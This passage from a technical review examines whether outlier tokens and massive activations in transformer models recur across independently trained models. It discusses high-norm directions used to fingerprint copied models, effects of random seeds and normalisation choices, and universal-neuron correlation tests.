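Even in the giant model, labels made this way could mislead. Its outliers tend to fall on background, so the patches that activate an outlier feature most will usually show sky, grass or a wall. A vision-language model given only those patches will describe texture, even if the token's vector encodes the breed of a dog elsewhere in the picture. Darcet and colleagues' probes test for such information in the tokens, which labels based on the outliers' locations can miss. Varma and colleagues found good agreement between their labels and CLIP's representation of the same activations, but the problem remains if the features are still interpreted from the patches. Training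 one probe for texture and another for object category on the same outlier tokens would test the texture-sink hypothesis more directly.

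## Whether the same features arise in other models

Probes and interventions examine one model at a time, so at most they can show that a feature is universal across inputs. To test the stronger claim that it is universal across models, researchers have to compare independently trained models. Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison while developing a way to recognise copied language models.

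Researchers have proposed using a model's high-norm direction as its signature. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights and usually changes them little, so a fine-tuned copy should keep its parent's direction. They calculated the direction for LLaMA2-7B from the weights of the layers where outliers appear and disappear, and found very small angles between it and the directions of four versions fine-tuned for conversation or programming. The angles to the direction of LLaMA3-8B, which Meta trained separately, were all close to 90 degrees.

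The method also placed LLaMA3.1 near LLaMA3, and Vicuna 1.5 near LLaMA2 rather than near the earlier Vicuna models. Both results match what the developers have published about the models' training.

### Why a right angle proves little

Independently trained models have no common coordinate system, so the 90-degree angle between the raw LLaMA2 and LLaMA3 vectors has no clear meaning and doesn't show that the models' directions are unrelated.

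Suppose we rotate all of a model's hidden vectors with the same matrix $Q$, so that $h$ becomes $Qh$. We can compensate by changing every matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ that reads from the residual stream to $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$, and every matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that writes to it to $QW_{\text{out}}$. Then

$$W_{\text{in}}Q^\top(Qh) = W_{\text{in}}h$$

and each block computes with the same numbers as before. RMSNorm causes no trouble, because rotation preserves length and we can move its learned weights into the next matrix. The rotated model gives the same answers as the original, but its high-norm direction is now $Q\mu$, and we can choose $Q$ to put this at right angles to $\mu$. Two models can therefore have perpendicular directions and still do exactly the same thing. The same trick would let someone who copied a model hide its signature.

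Two random directions in a high-dimensional space would also be nearly perpendicular. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between them averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For $d=4{,}096$ the standard deviation is 1/64, which corresponds to an angle about 0.9 degrees away from 90. Real high-norm directions aren't random, because most of their length is in a few coordinates. But coordinates are numbered arbitrarily, and two vectors with large entries in different coordinates are nearly perpendicular whatever function those entries serve.

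A fairer comparison would first align the two spaces. Researchers could run the same texts through both models and find the rotation that best maps the first model's vectors $a_i$ onto the second model's vectors $b_i$:

$$\min_Q \sum_i \lVert Qa_i - b_i\rVert^2$$

They would have to fit $Q$ on ordinary tokens and then test it on outliers. Fitting it on the outliers would guarantee success, because for any two directions, some rotation carries one onto the other. Even a proper fit might not give a clear answer if ordinary tokens hardly vary along the high-norm direction, because they would then provide little information about where $Q$ should send it.

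We can also compare which tokens become outliers in each model, at what depth, and how later blocks use them. This doesn't require the models to share coordinates. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels at which models can be similar. Two models may compute the same outputs, use the same algorithm, represent the same information, or have individual components with the same specialised function. Outlier tokens could be universal at one of these levels and not at another.

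### What recurs, and where it doesn't

Outlier features behave similarly in different language models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in the six Llama and Qwen models listed earlier, the extreme values appear in the first fifth of the network and disappear in the last tenth. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 64 blocks when attention and feed-forward blocks are counted separately, they appear at block 4 and disappear at block 62. But the Qwen models follow much of Llama's design, so these are not six independent cases.

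Wang and colleagues found high-norm tokens in most of the language models they examined, whatever the training data, the language, the model's size or the way it encodes word order. The broadest survey comes from Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. They tested 18 language models, each with and without a start token. With the token, 17 of them had massive activations. The two teams also found several exceptions and differences:

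| Model | Outlier tokens or massive activations | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | None among the first words | Wang and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Present with a start token | Owen and colleagues |
| Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B | Present only with a start token | Owen and colleagues |
| Gemma 3, three sizes | Present either way, but much smaller without a start token | Owen and colleagues |
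| OLMo-7B-0724 | Present | Owen and colleagues |
| OLMo-2-7B | None | Owen and colleagues |
| BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa | None | Wang and colleagues |

The two results for Mistral may be compatible. Wang and colleagues looked at the first word of a sentence, while Owen and colleagues put a start token before the text. The three older Gemma models have massive activations only when the text begins with this token. If Mistral behaves the same way, both teams are right, and the trigger differs between models, since in Llama and Qwen almost any token becomes an outlier when it comes first.

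Wang and colleagues suggest that causal attention may help produce high-norm tokens. They point out that Mistral uses a modified form of it, in which each token attends only to a window of recent tokens, and that BERT-type models have no causal mask. But the first token attends only to itself with or without a window, so the window could affect that token only through what the model learned in training. Vision transformers are a more serious problem for this suggestion, because they develop outliers without a causal mask.

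BERT-type models also differ in where they normalise. They rescale the running total itself after every block, so a giant vector cannot carry over from one block to the next. Llama and most recent models rescale only the copy that each block reads, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues identify this as the reason massive activations and attention sinks occur together. The comparison with BERT therefore cannot, on its own, separate the effect of the attention mask from that of normalisation.

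OLMo is a more useful case, because the same organisation trained a version with massive activations and a later one, OLMo 2, without them. OLMo 2 normalises the output of each block, and also the queries and keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that similar changes nearly eliminate massive activations in their own models. Other things also changed between the two OLMo versions, so the comparison only suggests that the normalisation removed them.

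Even in models that have outliers, the outliers do not always behave the same way. In Falcon-2-11B, the largest activation grows in several steps, and in some Gemma models it keeps growing from layer to layer. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B, massive activations also occur at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold". Models also differ in how much their performance depends on massive activations. Setting these activations to zero raised perplexity on WikiText from 7.26 to more than 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models this would harm.

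Outliers in DINOv2 vision transformers, unlike those in language models, appear late in training and only in the larger models. Their direction also changes from layer to layer, so a model has no single high-norm direction to compare with another model's. Researchers would first have to decide which layers correspond.

### What changes with the random seed

Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints of Pythia-1B 10,000 steps apart and found that the direction stabilizes within one training run. This doesn't show that a second model would learn the same direction.

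In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. The three largest coordinates at the attention sink were 357, 130 and 966 in one version of Pythia-410m; 110, 345 and 27 in a second; and 424, 584 and 216 in a third. In the first version, the final top three held the top ranks from about step 4,000 of 143,000. The top three also stayed the same across ten unrelated passages of text. The coordinates are therefore universal across inputs, though they differ between models.

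By itself, the lack of overlap means little. Pythia-410m has 1,024 coordinates, and three random sets of three would have nothing in common about 97% of the time. If the numbering is arbitrary, we should expect different numbers even from models that learned the same feature. (Two smaller models that the team trained themselves did share coordinate 399, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time.)

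Models with the same design and data but different seeds also differed in ways that are more informative, because they do not depend on how the coordinates are numbered. The number of coordinates that carry the sink ranged from one to three. The layer where the large values first appeared and the position of the sink in the text also varied.

The study also shows that a vector's direction can change even when its largest coordinates stay the same. In Pythia-410m, the same three coordinates were largest at steps 16,000 and 143,000, but their share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% to 99%. That increase requires the vector to turn by at least 36 degrees. So the direction can drift a long way over a whole run even if the angle between neighbouring checkpoints is small.

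McClendon and colleagues do not know why some coordinates end up large and others fade. They rule out several explanations, including a fixed total size that the coordinates must share. They also mention earlier work by Elhage and colleagues, who traced the concentration of large values in single coordinates to Adam, a common optimiser that scales each weight's update separately.

### Shared design or shared content

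Independently trained models could develop similar outliers because they learned the same thing about language, or because they have the same design and run into the same numerical problem. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the design and keeping the training text the same.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues nearly eliminated massive activations in their 7-billion-parameter models by changing normalisation, but attention sinks remained. Owen and colleagues found much the same in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. When they replaced normalisation with a squashing function, the largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47, but attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less than before.

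The size of the attention heads also affects sinks and the largest activation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues kept the total capacity of the heads constant and divided it differently. With 512 heads of dimension 8, 11% of the possible sinks formed, by their measure, and the largest activation was 1,205. With 32 heads of dimension 128, the figures were 46% and 3,818. They argue that a head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from the others.

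Training settings have a similar influence. McClendon and colleagues varied weight decay, the penalty on large weights, and found that the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Quadrupling the penalty therefore roughly halves the peak. Such a regular dependence on an optimiser setting would be strange if the activation encoded a fact about language.

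They also tested a possible reason for outliers that has nothing to do with content. Training adjusts weights using gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would affect the error. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so gradients from all of them accumulate there. Chen and colleagues proposed earlier in 2026 that a large vector protects the network from this, because normalisation limits the gradient $g_x$ that reaches the token's vector $x$:

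$$\lVert g_x\rVert \le \frac{\lVert\gamma\rVert_\infty\,\lVert g_y\rVert}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

Here $g_y$ is the gradient at the output of the normalisation step, $\lVert\gamma\rVert_\infty$ is the step's largest learned weight, and $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the root-mean-square size of the token's entries. Making the token ten times as large reduces the limit to a tenth. When McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time, the gradient changed roughly as the formula predicts. This follows almost directly from the mathematics of normalisation, so the result confirms that large vectors have this effect but doesn't show that networks develop them because of this effect. If they do, training would favour an outlier in any model with this kind of normalisation and a strong sink, whatever the training data.

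The outlier survives some changes of design. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested models of 160 and 290 million parameters whose residual stream has four channels, one of them protected and used only for reading out the answer. The larger model still formed a massive activation at the start token in the protected channel, which should have stayed clean. Its outlier coordinates stood out less than in a standard model, with a ratio of 7.0 instead of 28.3. Normalising the queries and keys suppressed the outliers. The tendency to form them is evidently strong as long as the attention mechanism stays the same.

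Similar outliers may also have different causes. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that giving each attention head an extra learned key and value removed massive activations from GPT-2. Owen and colleagues reproduced this, but the same change did not remove massive activations from their 1-billion-parameter Llama model, where the largest activation was 1,512 with the extra key and value and 1,416 without them. In the layers just after the massive activations appeared, attention went to the extra pair, but from about layer 6 it returned to the start token.

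Together, these experiments support shared design as the reason outliers recur, though they do not completely rule out shared content. All language models read texts that have beginnings and sentence boundaries, and the outliers tend to occur there. But a model can mark the beginning of a text without a massive activation, as the models with altered normalisation do.

### Universal neurons and the trouble with constants

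Interpretability researchers have a standard test for whether models share a feature. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to neurons, the hidden units inside feed-forward blocks. They ran 100 million tokens of text through five GPT-2 models with different random seeds and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For neuron $i$ in one model and neuron $j$ in another, with activations $v^i$ and $v^j$, they computed the correlation

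$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v^i-\mu_i)(v^j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

where $\mu$ is a neuron's mean activation and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. This avoids the coordinate problem, because it compares neurons by the inputs that activate them and ignores their numbering.

A neuron counted as universal if its best correlation with a neuron in each of the other four models, averaged over the four, exceeded a baseline by more than 0.5. The baseline was the neuron's best correlation with random mixtures of each model's neurons. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2 (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.16% in the small version. Many universal neurons had a clear meaning. Some responded to a single letter of the alphabet, some to a comma just before the current token, and some to medical texts.

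In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five small GPT-2 models through training, using 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Their criterion was easier to meet, since a neuron needed a match in only one other model at a time. Setting all universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions far more than setting all the others to zero, even though there are about twenty times as many others.

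This test is undefined for a constant unit. If $v^i$ never changes, then $v^i-\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are both always zero, and the correlation is zero divided by zero. If a unit has a large constant part and a small variable one, the correlation depends only on the variable part, because the formula subtracts the mean. Applied to the outlier vectors of two models, the test would therefore remove the shared component $\mu$ and compare only the input-specific parts $r(x)$. Centred kernel alignment, the method that Lappe and Giese used, has the same limitation because it also subtracts the mean.

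The result depends on which tokens the test includes. A neuron that is large at the start of every text and near zero elsewhere is constant across first tokens but varies over the whole text. Suppose such a neuron has the value 10 at the first of every 1,024 tokens, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 everywhere. If two models each had a neuron like this, the two neurons would have a correlation of about 0.91, even though they share only the position where they are active.

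Gurnee and colleagues found 105 universal neurons that respond to the token at the beginning of a text, apparently near-duplicates of one another. Most of the neurons with exceptionally large weights also responded to this token. This is probably the best evidence that something related to outlier tokens is universal across models. However, the correlation only compares when these neurons are active. The models all detect the start of a text, but each could add a different vector when it does.

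The start token's role in attention may also be shared across models. In one of the medium-sized models, Gurnee and colleagues found that attending to the start token typically adds very little to a head's output, 19.4 times less in the median head than the average for other tokens. A head that attends only to the start token therefore has almost no effect, and the team found individual neurons that raise or lower attention to this token. They describe the vector a head reads from it as constant for all prompts and without semantic content. If this role does recur across models, it may be a shared control mechanism rather than a shared concept.

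Start-of-text neurons may also explain part of Nandan and colleagues' result. Setting a neuron to zero removes its constant part as well as its variation, and removing a constant can do great damage, as it does with massive activations. Replacing each universal neuron's activation with its mean at that kind of token would show how much of the effect comes from information about the text.

For vision transformers, the position of the outliers offers a better test because it changes from image to image, so two models could agree or disagree. Researchers could run the same photographs through two independently trained models and check whether the outliers fall on the same patches more often than expected from a general tendency to fall on plain background. They could also test whether the input-specific parts of the two models' outliers vary together across images.

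### What untrained networks share

Two untrained networks with the same design have learned nothing, so any pattern they share must come from the design or from how researchers measure the pattern. *Bag of Dims*, a 2026 Amazon paper by Nalagatla, used such networks as a control for a pattern that looks the same for every input.

Nalagatla plotted all 2,560 coordinates of Qwen 3.5-4B across its 32 layers for 20 different prompts. Each time, the values spread out from layer to layer in the same shape. Networks with random weights, including language models, a version of DINOv2 and a model for sound, produced this shape too, so it is not evidence of a learned structure that all inputs share. The shape arises from plotting many coordinates together. If each block adds an independent random update with standard deviation $s$, the spread after $l$ blocks is $s\sqrt{l}$ for any prompt.

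Training did change the pattern inside this shape. In untrained networks, the values spread evenly and symmetrically around zero, while in trained ones they formed a pinch and uneven bands. Information about meaning also depended on training. Nalagatla tested whether the sign of a single coordinate could identify words from 175 categories, such as animals or professions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best coordinates averaged 0.80 in the trained Qwen model and 0.77 in Gemma 3-4B. With random weights, the scores were 0.60 to 0.68, and no category reached the threshold for detection.

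These plots cover all coordinates and do not single out outlier tokens. The giant norms are learned, since they emerge during training in both Pythia and DINOv2. But the similarity of the outlier vectors across inputs needs the same control, because part of it could exist before training. Researchers could compare the longest patch vectors in an untrained vision transformer across images, then subtract their similarity from that of the trained model's outliers.
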